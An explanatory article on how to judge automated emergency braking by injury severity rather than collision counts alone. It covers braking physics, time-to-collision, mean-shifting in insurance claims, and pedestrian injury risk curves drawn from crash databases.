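# Measuring injury severity when evaluating automated emergency braking

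## How emergency braking works and how its results are recorded

Automated emergency braking (AEB) is a vehicle safety system that applies the brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision. It combines forward-facing sensors, software that calculates whether the car is about to collide with something ahead, and control over the ordinary brakes. Some regulators and test bodies call the same kind of system "advanced" or "autonomous" emergency braking. The driver can override AEB at any moment, for instance by steering or fully pressing the accelerator.

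Automated emergency braking (AEB) should stop the car short of an obstacle or, if there is no longer room to stop, at least reduce the speed at which the car hits it. Engineers often summarise results with a collision rate, the share of test runs or simulated scenarios that end in any contact. This rate measures only how often AEB avoids a collision. To judge the benefit of slower impacts, evaluators also need to know how fast the car was moving when it struck, whom it struck, and how badly an impact at that speed tends to injure people.

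Nearly every new car in the United States now has AEB. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a news release from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, all 20 carmakers that signed a pledge in 2016 have met its final goal: AEB on at least 95% of the cars, SUVs, pickups and vans they sell there, up to a rated weight of 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). A system meets the pledge's low standard if it cuts the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approaches the target at 25 mph and hits it at 15 mph (24 km/h) therefore passes. Many current models do much better, but they do not always avoid contact. Preliminary government tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency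 Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release from the US road-safety regulator.

### From detection to braking

Commercial emergency braking systems are complicated and mostly secret. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) describes a simplified system that is easier to follow, built to run on drone recordings of real traffic.

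Emergency braking begins with detecting another road user. Betschinske and Peters left out the sensors. They treated a road user as detected if its centre lay inside a 60-degree field of view reaching 200 metres, and the program received that road user's position, speed and acceleration from the recording. A real car has to work these out from radar and camera signals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Research on Longitudinal Active Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Emergency Braking Pedestrian System*, used a radar that measures the distance and angle to a pedestrian. Trigonometry converts these into how far ahead and how far to the side the person is.

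The simplified AEB then predicts the paths of the car and each detected road user over the next five seconds, assuming that each continues its present motion, including any turning and acceleration. If two predicted outlines touch within that time, the software registers a predicted collision. The prediction must persist for more than 0.3 seconds before the software proceeds, which screens out momentary errors.

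The third step is to estimate how soon the collision will come. The usual measure is time to collision (TTC), the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction:

TTC = distance to the obstacle ÷ relative speed

A car doing 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) that is 20 metres from a standing pedestrian has a TTC of 1.4 seconds. The formula is cheap to compute many times a second, and it breaks down in some ordinary situations. Suppose two cars follow each other at 50 km/h, one second (13.9 metres) apart, and the front one brakes at 4 m/s². At that instant the relative speed is zero, so the formula divides by zero and gives no warning at all. Yang and colleagues deal with this by adding relative acceleration, which means solving

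gap + (relative speed × t) + ½ × (relative acceleration × t²) = 0

for the time t, where closing motion counts as negative. For the two cars the answer is about 2.6 seconds. Even this version becomes unreliable once the car is braking, because speed, distance and deceleration all keep changing. In the system that Yang and colleagues designed, the software stops recalculating TTC once braking has begun and simply keeps the brake signal on.

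The system then warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does nothing. A warning helps only if it leaves the driver time to act. Yang and colleagues put driver reaction time at 0.3 to 1 second and the time the brakes need to take hold at 0.2 to 0.9 seconds, and they set the warning to start 1.5 seconds before the braking threshold. The simplified AEB brakes moderately when TTC falls below 1.6 seconds and fully when it falls below 0.6 seconds. Betschinske and Peters took these thresholds from an early commercial system of 2009.

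Systems start braking this late to avoid false activations. At a TTC of 1.6 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h can still be more than two metres from the point of impact, and may well be on the pavement, about to stop at the kerb. Braking hard for every such pedestrian would startle drivers and risk rear-end collisions, and drivers who lose trust in a system may switch it off. Waiting makes the prediction more certain but leaves less distance to brake, so designers who wait accept that some collisions will still happen, at reduced speed.

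### How fast the car is still going

How much reduced follows from school physics. Take a car that starts braking at speed v0 and slows at a constant rate a. After t seconds its speed is v = v0 − at, and it has covered a distance d = v0t − ½at². Eliminating t between the two equations gives

v² = v0² − 2ad

Here v is the car's speed after d metres of braking. If d is the distance to the pedestrian when braking starts, v is the collision speed, which is the car's speed at first contact. If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops in less than d metres. Speeds are in metres per second, which is km/h divided by 3.6.

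A deceleration of 9 m/s² is a reasonable estimate for hard braking in good conditions. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft that reproduces the United Nations regulation on AEB, uses this figure to define a dry road with good grip. Rain, ice or worn tyres reduce the deceleration a car can achieve.

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 m/s) and braking at 9 m/s² stops in 13.89² ÷ 18, or about 10.7 metres. If the brakes come on only 8 metres before the pedestrian, the car hits the pedestrian at √(192.9 − 144), or about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Those 8 metres remove only half the car's speed, and another 2.7 metres would have removed the rest. This is because constant braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount every metre, so the speed itself falls slowly at first and very fast at the end.

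The first car, travelling at 50 km/h, just manages to stop if it brakes 10.7 metres from the pedestrian. A second car travelling 10 km/h faster that brakes equally hard from the same point hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. A different deceleration, if shared by both cars, would change the first car's stopping distance, but a second car braking from that distance would still hit the pedestrian at √(60² − 50²) km/h.

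Small delays matter for the same reason. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the stopping-distance formula that Yang and colleagues use adds the distance the car covers in the meantime, which is its speed multiplied by the sum of the dead time and half the build-up time. (The formula also adds about 2 metres of clearance so that the car stops short of the person.) If the dead time is 0.1 seconds and the build-up time is 0.2 seconds, the effective delay is 0.2 seconds, which adds 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. A car whose software calls for full braking exactly 10.7 metres away would stop in time if the brakes reached full force immediately, but with this delay it hits the person at about 25 km/h.

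The same algebra shows what a fixed TTC threshold can achieve. To stop for a stationary obstacle, a car needs a TTC of at least v0 ÷ 2a when full braking begins. That is 0.77 seconds at 50 km/h and 0.93 at 60. Full braking at 0.6 seconds is therefore enough only up to about 39 km/h, even with brakes that bite instantly. From 50 km/h it leaves an impact at 24 km/h, unless the earlier moderate braking has already taken some speed off. (The UN regulation tolerates 25 km/h in that case.)

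### What a test writes down

An avoided collision is one that would have happened without the system and does not happen with it. A mitigated collision still happens, but at a lower speed. In the example above, braking 8 metres out mitigates the collision by reducing the impact speed from 50 km/h to 25 km/h. In a collision rate, that run counts the same as one in which the brakes never came on.

The information needed to tell the two apart is usually recorded. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the rulebook for track tests in Europe's consumer crash-testing programme, requires testers to record the position, speed, acceleration and rate of turn of both the car and the target at least 100 times a second. Speed must be accurate to 0.1 km/h and position to 3 centimetres. To identify when AEB starts, testers find the first reading with deceleration above 3 m/s²,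 then trace back to where it first passed 1 m/s². Contact occurs when a line around the car's bodywork meets an imaginary box around the dummy, and the car's speed at that instant is the collision speed. If the target is moving, testers subtract its speed along the car's direction of travel, which gives the closing speed when the target is a vehicle.

Five kinds of result matter for severity:

| Result | Where it comes from |
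| --- | --- |
| Contact | Whether the outlines of the car and another road user met |
| Collision speed | The car's speed at first contact; between two vehicles, testers also note the closing speed |
| Who was hit | The scenario: a pedestrian, a cyclist, or the occupants of one or both vehicles |
| Injury risk | A calculation from collision speed or, for occupants, from delta-v, the change in velocity that the impact causes |
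| Lane departure | The position log: whether the car left its own lane during or after the manoeuvre |

Track tests are good for the first two and weak on the last two. A Euro NCAP run ends at contact, so it doesn't record where the car goes next. The targets are soft to limit damage to them and the car, and hitting a foam dummy produces no injuries to count. A simulation can continue past the impact if its builders have modelled what happens then, but it doesn't produce injuries to count either. In both cases, evaluators have to calculate injuries from speed.

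That calculation needs a scale for injuries, and nearly all crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). It grades each injury by its threat to life as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (untreatable). People in crashes usually have several injuries, so researchers describe each person by their highest score, the maximum AIS or MAIS. Someone with injuries at levels 1, 2 and 3 has a MAIS of 3, and so does someone with four injuries at level 3. A common cut-off in this field is "MAIS 3+", which means serious or worse. The scores are ranks, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, which makes it hard to add injuries up.

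An injury risk function is a formula that converts collision speed or delta-v into the probability of a given injury level, such as the chance that a pedestrian hit by a car at 25 km/h suffers a MAIS 3+ injury. Researchers usually fit the formula to records of real crashes. The probability applies to a population, so it cannot be used to determine what would have happened to any one person.

### Compared with what

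Every claim about avoided or mitigated collisions needs a baseline, meaning a driver, vehicle or simple system whose results in the same scenarios are used for comparison. An impact at 25 km/h is a good result if the car would otherwise have hit at 50 km/h, but a poor one if an ordinary attentive driver would have stopped. ISO (2021), the international standards body, has published a technical report on using simulation to predict how a safety technology will perform in real traffic. According to the AI Standards Hub's summary, analysts run baseline simulations without the technology and "treatment" simulations with it, then compare the two sets on a chosen metric. The metric determines whether the comparison captures severity, since the same pair of runs can show no difference in the number of collisions but a large difference in collision speed.

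When the scenarios are reconstructions of particular crashes, this becomes counterfactual simulation, which replays the same crash with and without the system. One of the two runs is always partly invented. To decide which of their system's brake activations had been necessary, Betschinske and Peters counted an activation as correct if a collision would have followed had the car not slowed down. But many of the recorded drivers had slowed down, so they replaced each one with an imaginary driver who ignores the hazard and follows the recorded path at constant acceleration. They also assumed that everyone else on the road would have moved as recorded. An inattentive driver is a reasonable stand-in when the system's main purpose is to cover for inattention, but this choice favors the system when estimating how much good it does. If the imaginary driver braked half a second before impact, that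 would already reduce the collision speed, and the estimated benefit of the same AEB would be smaller.

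## What a collision count leaves out

The argument against judging AEB by its collision rate alone is that harm rises steeply with speed, and that systems differ in how fast the collisions they fail to prevent are. If both are true, the system with the fewest collisions does not necessarily do the least harm.

Suppose engineers run two systems through the same 100 simulated emergencies. System A has 10 collisions, all at 15 km/h. System B has 5, all at 60 km/h. B wins on collision rate, 5% to 10%. A crude way to bring in severity is to square the speed of each collision and add up the squares, since a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed:

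A: 10 × 15² = 2,250

B: 5 × 60² = 18,000

On this measure, B does eight times as much harm as A. B still does worse without the squaring, since the collision speeds add up to 150 km/h for A and 300 km/h for B. B would do less harm than A only if a collision at 60 km/h did less than twice the harm of one at 15 km/h, which is hard to believe for injuries to people.

The example is invented and assumes a large gap in collision speed between the two systems. If B's five collisions happened at 20 km/h, its sum of squares would be 2,000, slightly below A's, and choosing by collision count would have favored the right system. Whether counts mislead in practice depends on how steeply harm rises with speed and how much real systems differ.

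### How steeply harm rises with speed

Kinetic energy describes the car, and an injury measure has to describe the people. Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026), in *Will it stop?*, drove two production cars at a stationary dummy car and then estimated what the systems' failures could have meant for people in a real crash. They used a common form of injury risk function:

probability of injury = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + βv))

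Here v is the collision speed. The constants α and β come from an earlier study of real crashes, with a separate pair for each injury level (minor, moderate, and serious or fatal). All three probabilities rise with speed along an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at low speeds, steep in the middle, and flat again at high speeds, where injury is almost certain. Squared speed has no upper limit, so it exaggerates the difference between two very fast impacts. At lower speeds it can understate the difference, because the risk of a serious injury can grow by a larger factor than squared speed does.

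*Estimating the Contributions of Automatic Emergency Braking to Achieving Vision Zero* predicts that a 34% cut in delta-v in frontal crashes would reduce injuries of MAIS 2 or worse by 70%. If harm were proportional to the square of delta-v, the same cut would reduce it by only 56% (1 − 0.66²). A 70% reduction is about what would result if harm were proportional to the cube. The prediction comes from an injury model that also accounts for seat-belt use and age, so it can be no more accurate than that model.

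Sander and Lübbe (2018), in *Market penetration of intersection AEB*, found a similar gap between crashes and injuries. They re-simulated 792 German crashes in which two cars had driven straight across each other's path at a junction. Fitting every car with a wide-angle AEB system prevented about 80% of the crashes and about 90% of the injuries of MAIS 2 or worse. The remaining crashes therefore produced about half as many of these injuries per crash as before, so the collision count understates what AEB achieved.

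### Which collisions a system leaves

The second premise is weaker than it looks. If two systems differ only in that one brakes later, and an obstacle stays in the car's path, the later-braking system never avoids a collision that the earlier one fails to avoid, and it never hits the obstacle at a lower speed. A collision count and a measure of harm must therefore rank the two systems the same way.

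Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, compared a pair of this kind. Their basic algorithm brakes when the car will soon be unable to avoid the crash by braking. The more advanced one also waits until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle comfortably, which is meant to spare drivers needless interventions. The researchers ran both on rear-end crashes from three sources: reconstructions of real crashes in Germany, and artificial crashes built from drone recordings and from in-car recordings. The basic algorithm avoided more crashes in all three sets, and the crashes it left were slower. (The waiting bought little. In 131 near-crashes from the in-car recordings, the activations that the researchers counted as false fell from 28 to about 25.)

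Two systems can rank differently by collision count and by harm only if each outperforms the other in some emergencies. Carrier Management (2022) reported on a talk describing two such systems from insurance records, given by Kay Wakeman of the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS that analyses insurance claims. A Mazda system worked only at low speeds and eliminated cheap claims, while a General Motors package of warnings worked only at high speeds and reduced expensive ones. Most claims come from low-speed bumps, so a simple count favours the low-speed system, but an evaluator who cares about serious injuries might well prefer the high-speed one.

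The collisions that remain with a single system can also differ greatly between types of emergency. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) gives simulation results for a system that the European PROSPECT project designed to protect pedestrians and cyclists. In one type of crash, the system avoided 112 of 131 collisions and slowed the other 19. In another, it avoided only 53 of 143 and slowed the other 90. A collision count for the second type includes the 37% of collisions avoided but not the benefit in the other 63%, where the person was hit at a lower speed. Another system that avoided 60 of those 143 collisions but did nothing about the other 83 would have a better collision rate.

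A collision count can rank two systems correctly and still greatly misstate how much more harm one causes than the other. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that do all the driving, in 10,000 simulated traffic scenes. One had learned only by driving among copies of itself, and the other had also learned from a small amount of human driving. The first caused 213 collisions and the second 62, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. Delta-v exceeded 15 mph (24 km/h) in 23.3% of the first program's collisions and 2.0% of the second's, or about 50 collisions compared with one.

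I would not lean hard on those exact figures.

The first program's reported mean delta-v of 2.10 m/s doesn't fit the breakdown by speed, which implies a mean of at least 2.5 m/s. A share based on a single fast collision would double if there were one more.

### Fewer collisions, more harm

Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) produced an actual reversal in *How to Brake?*, which simulates three heavy vehicles of 4.5, 5.5 and 5.9 tonnes driving in a line, 5 to 10 metres apart, at 65 to 72 km/h. The front vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can and alerts the others by radio. The middle vehicle starts to brake after 0.5 seconds. The rear one starts after 0.8 seconds and always brakes at full force.

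Only the middle vehicle can vary how hard it brakes, and it can brake at up to 7 m/s², compared with 6 m/s² for the other two. If it brakes too gently, it hits the vehicle in front, but if it brakes fully, the vehicle behind may not stop in time. Under full braking, a larger starting gap can make the rear collision more severe, because the middle vehicle loses more speed before the rear one hits it.

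Wang and colleagues define harm by the closing speed v and the two masses:

harm to the vehicle in front = v² × (mass of the vehicle behind ÷ combined mass)

harm to the vehicle behind = v² × (mass of the vehicle in front ÷ combined mass)

The lighter vehicle takes the larger share, and the two shares add up to v². A touch at zero closing speed does not count as a collision. The result measures energy, not injury, so it can be used to rank strategies but not to estimate the probability that anyone is hurt.

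The researchers compared three ways of controlling the middle vehicle. The baseline, an analytical method, calculates the total harm for every possible constant deceleration and picks the one with the least harm. The second is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards, which can vary the braking from moment to moment. Its training penalised fast collisions, close approaches and jerky braking, and gave a fixed bonus for any run without a collision. The third, a hybrid, predicts the harm from both methods and uses the one with less. Each controlled the middle vehicle in 5,000 runs with varying gaps. The last row of the table below divides average harm by collision rate.

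| | Analytical baseline | Learned policy | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with a collision | 4,263 | 3,737 | 2,995 |
| Collision rate | 85.3% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| Average harm, all runs | 9.9 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Average harm, runs with a collision | 11.6 | 16.4 | 12.3 |

The learned policy collided in 12% fewer runs than the baseline but caused 24% more harm, so an evaluator who looked only at the collision rate would have chosen the more harmful policy.

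Wang and colleagues deliberately used a policy whose training had not yet converged, to show why a learned system needs a safety check, so this is not a fair test of learned braking. The result shows that collision count and harm can rank two braking strategies differently in the same scenarios, but not how often that happens with finished systems.

A second experiment used 10,000 scenarios with random gaps and with speeds between 65 and 79 km/h. It added the simplest strategy, full braking by the middle vehicle, and tested two hybrids built on different learning algorithms.

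| | Collision rate | Average harm | Harm compared with full braking | Harm compared with analytical baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 | – | – |
| Analytical baseline | 85.2% | 9.9 | −71% | – |
| Hybrid (SAC) | 59.0% | 5.7 | −83% | −42% |
| Hybrid (PPO) | 59.7% | 5.6 | −83% | −43% |

The analytical baseline results in 9% fewer collisions than full braking but 71% less harm. Almost all of the reduction in harm comes from lower collision speeds, which a collision count does not measure.

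The hybrids' headline result is an 83% reduction in harm compared with full braking. The analytical method, which involves no learning, already achieves most of that reduction. Compared with the analytical method, the hybrids reduce harm by about 43%, which is still a large improvement and isolates what the learned policies add.

The collisions in these simulations also happen at fairly low speeds. If harm is simply v², a value of 12 corresponds to a closing speed of about 3.5 m/s, or 12 km/h. Few people are seriously injured at such speeds, so a 43% cut in squared speed may not reduce serious injuries by 43%.

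### Averaging over the remaining collisions

The hybrid had far fewer collisions than the analytical baseline and did a quarter less harm overall, but its average per collision, shown in the last row of the first table, is higher (12.3 against 11.6). This is because the two averages cover different sets of runs. The hybrid avoided many of the baseline's collisions, so those runs don't count toward its average.

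In a hypothetical example, 100 crashes happen without AEB, 60 at 20 km/h and 40 at 50 km/h, so the mean collision speed is 32 km/h. AEB prevents the 60 slower crashes and reduces the speed of the rest from 50 to 40 km/h. Every crash has been prevented or made milder, but the mean collision speed has risen from 32 to 40 km/h.

An evaluator who reported only the mean speed of the collisions that still occurred would conclude that the system made crashes worse. Keeping all 100 cases in the average, with each avoided collision entered as zero, corrects this. The mean then falls from 32 to 16 km/h, and the sum of squared speeds falls by 48%, from 124,000 to 64,000.

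Insurers call this effect "mean shifting". In the talk that Carrier Management covered, Wakeman illustrated it with a pool of claims averaging $4,600. Once a safety system had removed the cheap ones, the average rose to just over $6,000, although no claim had grown. The same thing happens with real claims. *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (Moore, 2026) describes an HLDI comparison of otherwise identical cars from model years 2017 to 2022, with and without a bundle of crash avoidance features. Cars with the bundle had almost 40% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property. Their average claim was 15% higher, but the total cost was almost 30% lower.

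Expensive sensors cannot explain the higher average, because these claims pay for damage to the vehicle that was hit, which usually has nothing to do with the equipment on the car that hit it. The General Motors package that worked only at high speeds instead lowered the average claim by preventing expensive crashes. A beneficial system can therefore raise or lower the average cost of the remaining claims. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) recommends overall losses, the number of claims multiplied by their average cost, as the better indicator of economic impact.

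Simulation researchers can make the same correction if they publish both the collision rate and the mean impact speed of the collisions. *CCFM* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous test scenarios, reports the collision rate and defines collision severity as the mean relative speed at impact over the runs that ended in a collision. Multiplying the two gives the mean over all runs, counting runs without a collision as zero. In the example above, that is 40% × 40 km/h = 16 km/h. This works only for speed itself. If harm rises with the square of speed or faster, the evaluator has to calculate the harm of each collision before averaging.

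### Speed removed and speed remaining

Speed remaining is the collision speed with the system, and speed removed is the collision speed in the baseline run minus speed remaining. An impact that falls from 30 to 10 km/h and one that falls from 70 to 50 km/h both have 20 km/h of speed removed, but the second leaves a far more dangerous collision. The second reduction also removes more kinetic energy, since the squared speed falls by 2,400 rather than 800.

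The speed that AEB removes from a crash measures the system's contribution, so it depends on the baseline driver chosen for comparison. The speed that remains can be reported without a baseline, and it matters to anyone who deals with the crashes that still happen. Sander and Lübbe calculated that even with AEB in every car, a quarter of the vehicles still involved in their junction crashes would undergo a delta-v above 17 km/h. They concluded that seat belts, airbags and other crash protection must stay at a high standard.

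The example of 100 crashes also shows that much of the benefit can come from collisions that the system slows but does not prevent. Avoiding the 60 slow crashes reduces the sum of squares by 24,000 (60 × 20²). Slowing the other 40 reduces it by 36,000 (40 × (50² − 40²)), which is 60% of the total reduction. A collision rate does not reflect this part of the reduction because those 40 crashes still happen.

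### The case for counting

Counting collisions is still common. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), for instance, uses collision rates as its measure of safety. The main advantage of counting is that it requires no injury model.

The track tests by Cellina and colleagues show how many assumptions a severity estimate can add. In 20 of their AEB runs, at up to 70 km/h, the car stopped automatically 16 times and the test driver had to take over in the other 4. Anyone can check that count, but to estimate injuries, the researchers fitted a curve for the probability of failure at each speed and multiplied it by the probability of injury at that speed. With only four failures, the fitted effect of speed was not statistically significant, and the estimated change in the odds of failure per extra km/h ranged from −6% to +15%. The drivers had steered away,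 so there were no collision speeds to measure, and the researchers assumed impact at the full approach speed with no braking. They borrowed the injury constants from another study. They are open about these assumptions and call the result indicative, but a reader who doubts any of the steps also has to doubt the final injury estimate.

Collision counts are easier to audit, but they still depend on what counts as a collision. Wang and colleagues exclude contact at zero closing speed. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) records whether each simulated scene has an "at-fault" collision, meaning one to the front or side of the car. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the program trained without human data collided in 2.7% of scenes and was at fault in 2.1%. A reader can quickly understand such rules and apply them to the recordings. The strictest rule, which allows no contact at all,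 is even simpler, and US regulators chose it for their AEB standard.

Collision counts are also less sensitive to single events. In the comparison of systems A and B, one more collision at 60 km/h would add 3,600 to B's sum of squares, more than all ten of A's collisions combined. A total that depends on a few fast impacts can change a lot between repeats of the simulation with different random scenarios, so estimating it well takes many more runs than estimating a collision rate.

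Property damage also matters. A bump at 15 km/h may injure nobody and score close to zero on an injury measure, but somebody still has to pay for the repair, so A's ten bumps have a real cost. A collision count captures this cost only roughly, because repair bills also depend on speed. According to Autobody News' *HLDI Shows Impact on Claims from Auto-Emergency Braking, Changes to Powertrains*, a crash test of a Mercedes C-Class at 25 mph (40 km/h) caused more than $28,000 of damage, and one at 12 mph caused less.

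A count of damage claims also cannot replace a count of injuries. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) covers cars with several bundles of features. The simplest bundle, AEB with a collision warning, was associated with 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries to other people. The fullest bundle was associated with reductions of 39% and 21%, though the 21% was not statistically significant. HLDI estimates the number, average cost and total cost of damage claims but only the number of injury claims, so its injury measure is still a count, though of the outcome that matters.

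In simulations, an evaluator can make a similar compromise by counting only collisions above a stated speed, as Cornelisse and colleagues do with a 15 mph threshold. This needs no injury formula and is almost as easy to check as a plain count, but the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and impacts just below it are ignored. Olleja and colleagues describe the usual practice in counterfactual simulation as reporting the share of crashes avoided and the spread of impact speeds, or injury risks, in the crashes that remain. An evaluator can go further and publish the collision speed of every run with and without the system, recording each avoided collision as zero. Readers can then calculate the count, the speed removed and the speed remaining, and apply whichever injury formula they trust.

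## How collision speed predicts pedestrian injury

When the front of a car hits a pedestrian, collision speed is the best single predictor of how serious the injuries will be. To convert collision speeds into expected deaths, evaluators often use a formula that Rosén and Sander, of the car-safety supplier Autoliv, published in 2009 and re-examined in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*:

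P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

Here P is the probability that the pedestrian dies and v is the collision speed in km/h.

| Collision speed (km/h) | 15 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of death | 0.4% | 1.5% | 8% | 18% | 35% | 57% |

Each additional 10 km/h of collision speed multiplies the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by e^0.9, or about 2.5. When the risk is small, odds and probability are almost equal, so the risk also grows about 2.5-fold. If AEB halves the collision speed from 50 to 25 km/h, the risk of death falls by almost nine-tenths, from 8.3% to 0.9%.

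Suppose that systems A and B from the earlier example hit only adult pedestrians. A's ten collisions at 15 km/h would cause about 0.04 deaths per 100 runs (10 × 0.0039), and B's five at 60 km/h would cause about 0.91 (5 × 0.182). B does about 24 times as much harm as A when harm is measured in deaths, compared with eight times when it is measured by the square of speed.

### From crash records to a curve

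The formula comes from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), a database whose teams in Hanover and Dresden investigate crashes at the scene. Rosén and Sander selected pedestrians aged 15 or over whom the front of a passenger car had struck between 1999 and 2007, leaving out anyone already lying on the road. That gave them 490 people, of whom 36 died. (*Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019), which calls the formula "widely-adopted", cites 2,127 pedestrians, but most of those did not enter the fit.)

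The speeds of these cars were estimated rather than measured. In about 85% of GIDAS pedestrian cases, investigators estimate the car's deceleration and apply the braking formula given earlier to the distance the car covered between the collision and its stopping point. If a car stopped 12 metres after the collision and they estimate its deceleration at 7 m/s², they get a collision speed of about 47 km/h. If the true deceleration was 8 m/s², the car was travelling at about 50 km/h. In about 10% of cases, mostly faster rural crashes, the evidence is good enough to simulate the pedestrian's movement as well. In the remaining few, investigators rely mainly on witnesses.

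Each record then consists of an estimated speed and an outcome. Logistic regression assumes that an S-shaped curve of the form above links the two, with unknown constants in place of 6.9 and 0.09. For any pair of constants, the formula gives each of the 490 people a probability of dying, P. The software multiplies P for everyone who died by 1 − P for everyone who survived, and searches for the pair that makes this product largest. With only 36 deaths, other pairs fit nearly as well, so Rosén and Sander plot a 95% confidence interval around their curve.

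If the estimated speeds were all too high or too low, the whole curve would shift. Rosén and Sander think this is unlikely, because the median collision speed among those killed was 57 km/h, close to the 50 to 60 km/h in older Australian and British investigations. Random errors in the estimates make the fitted curve too flat, because they blur the difference between slow and fast crashes.

To estimate how much speed errors had flattened their curve, Rosén and Sander added further random errors to the speeds, refitted the curve, and repeated this with larger and larger errors. They then extrapolated the trend backwards to estimate the curve that error-free speeds would have produced. They estimated that the typical error in GIDAS was below 15% of the true speed, and concluded that their formula is reliable up to 50 km/h but may give risks that are slightly too low above that. The formula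 may therefore understate the benefit of slowing a car from, for example, 80 to 50 km/h.

Many medical records don't include the collision speed. Song's *Pedestrian Injury Case Reconstruction through Data Fusion and Machine Learning* describes a way to estimate the missing speeds in a Michigan trauma database. In four cases that could be checked against a physics-based reconstruction, the estimates differed from it by 9 km/h on average. For one pedestrian hit at about 50 km/h, an error of that size would lower the estimated risk of death to 4% or raise it to 17%.

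### Why older curves ran too high

Crash databases include nearly every death but omit many people who walked away. Suppose cars hit 100 pedestrians at 50 km/h, and 8 die. If all 8 deaths but only one in ten of the 92 survivors reach the database, it will contain 8 deaths among about 17 people, and the risk of death will appear to be 47% instead of 8%.

If a sample is missing nine-tenths of the survivors, the odds of death in it are ten times too high at every speed. In the formula, this subtracts ln 10, or 2.3, from the constant 6.9. The slope of 0.09 stays the same, so the whole curve moves left by 2.3 ÷ 0.09, or about 26 km/h. A biased sample can therefore show correctly how fast the odds rise with speed while greatly exaggerating the risk at any speed.

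*Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk* (Rosén, Stigson and Sander) reports that every paper written before 2000 used data heavily biased towards severe and fatal injuries. Some of those papers put the risk of death at 50 km/h between 40% and 90%. They also implied that pedestrians almost never survive collisions above 60 km/h, so AEB that slowed a car from 80 to 60 km/h would have had little benefit. On the curve corrected for this bias, the same braking lowers the risk of death from 57% to 18%.

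A British estimate from different data is close to the corrected curve. TransportXtra's *Speed link to casualties probed* (2010) reports that the research organisation TRL put the risk of death at 1% in a collision at 20 mph, 7% at 30 mph and 31% at 40 mph. The Rosén and Sander formula gives 2%, 7% and 25% at those speeds.

The usual correction is to weight the recorded cases. In the example of 100 pedestrians, each recorded survivor would count ten times, which brings the estimated risk back to 8%. Rosén and Sander calculated their weights by comparing GIDAS with national statistics.

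Weighting can substantially change the mix of injuries in a sample. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) fitted curves to 202 crashes, most of them from a Michigan database that deliberately collects severe cases. In the journal version (2025), a person with a MAIS of 1 counts as 2.4 cases and a person with a MAIS of 4 or 5 counts as a tenth of a case. This weighting cuts the share of people with a MAIS of 3 or higher from 56% to 25%.

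Weighting can only make a sample resemble the reference statistics, which are themselves incomplete. Monfort and Mueller weighted their sample to match crashes reported to the police. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a braking study, fits its own logistic curve to GIDAS and warns that its probabilities may be slightly too high because GIDAS contains no crashes without injuries. A simulation counts every contact, including gentle ones that nobody would report. The curves overstate the risk of injury in those gentle contacts, so an AEB system that turns fast collisions into slow ones looks somewhat less useful than it is.

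### Death, serious injury or moderate injury

Deaths are rare at the speeds where AEB leaves most of its collisions, so many evaluators use curves for lesser injuries as well. Lubbe, Wu and Jeppsson published a set in 2022, based on newer GIDAS records and including the pedestrian's age. Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, in *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, averaged these curves over the ages of American pedestrians, so that they depend only on speed. (The three work for Waymo, the robotaxi company, and an ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which an automated car may drive.)

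MAIS 2+: P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.824 − 0.060v))

MAIS 3+: P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.257 − 0.073v))

Death: P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(7.000 − 0.087v))

The table applies them to single collisions and then to systems A and B.

| | MAIS 2+ (moderate or worse) | MAIS 3+ (serious or worse) | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk at 15 km/h | 28% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Risk at 30 km/h | 49% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Risk at 50 km/h | 76% | 35% | 6.6% |
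| Risk at 60 km/h | 86% | 53% | 14% |
| System A, expected cases per 100 runs | 2.8 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| System B, expected cases per 100 runs | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.72 |
| B compared with A | 1.5 times | 6.5 times | 22 times |

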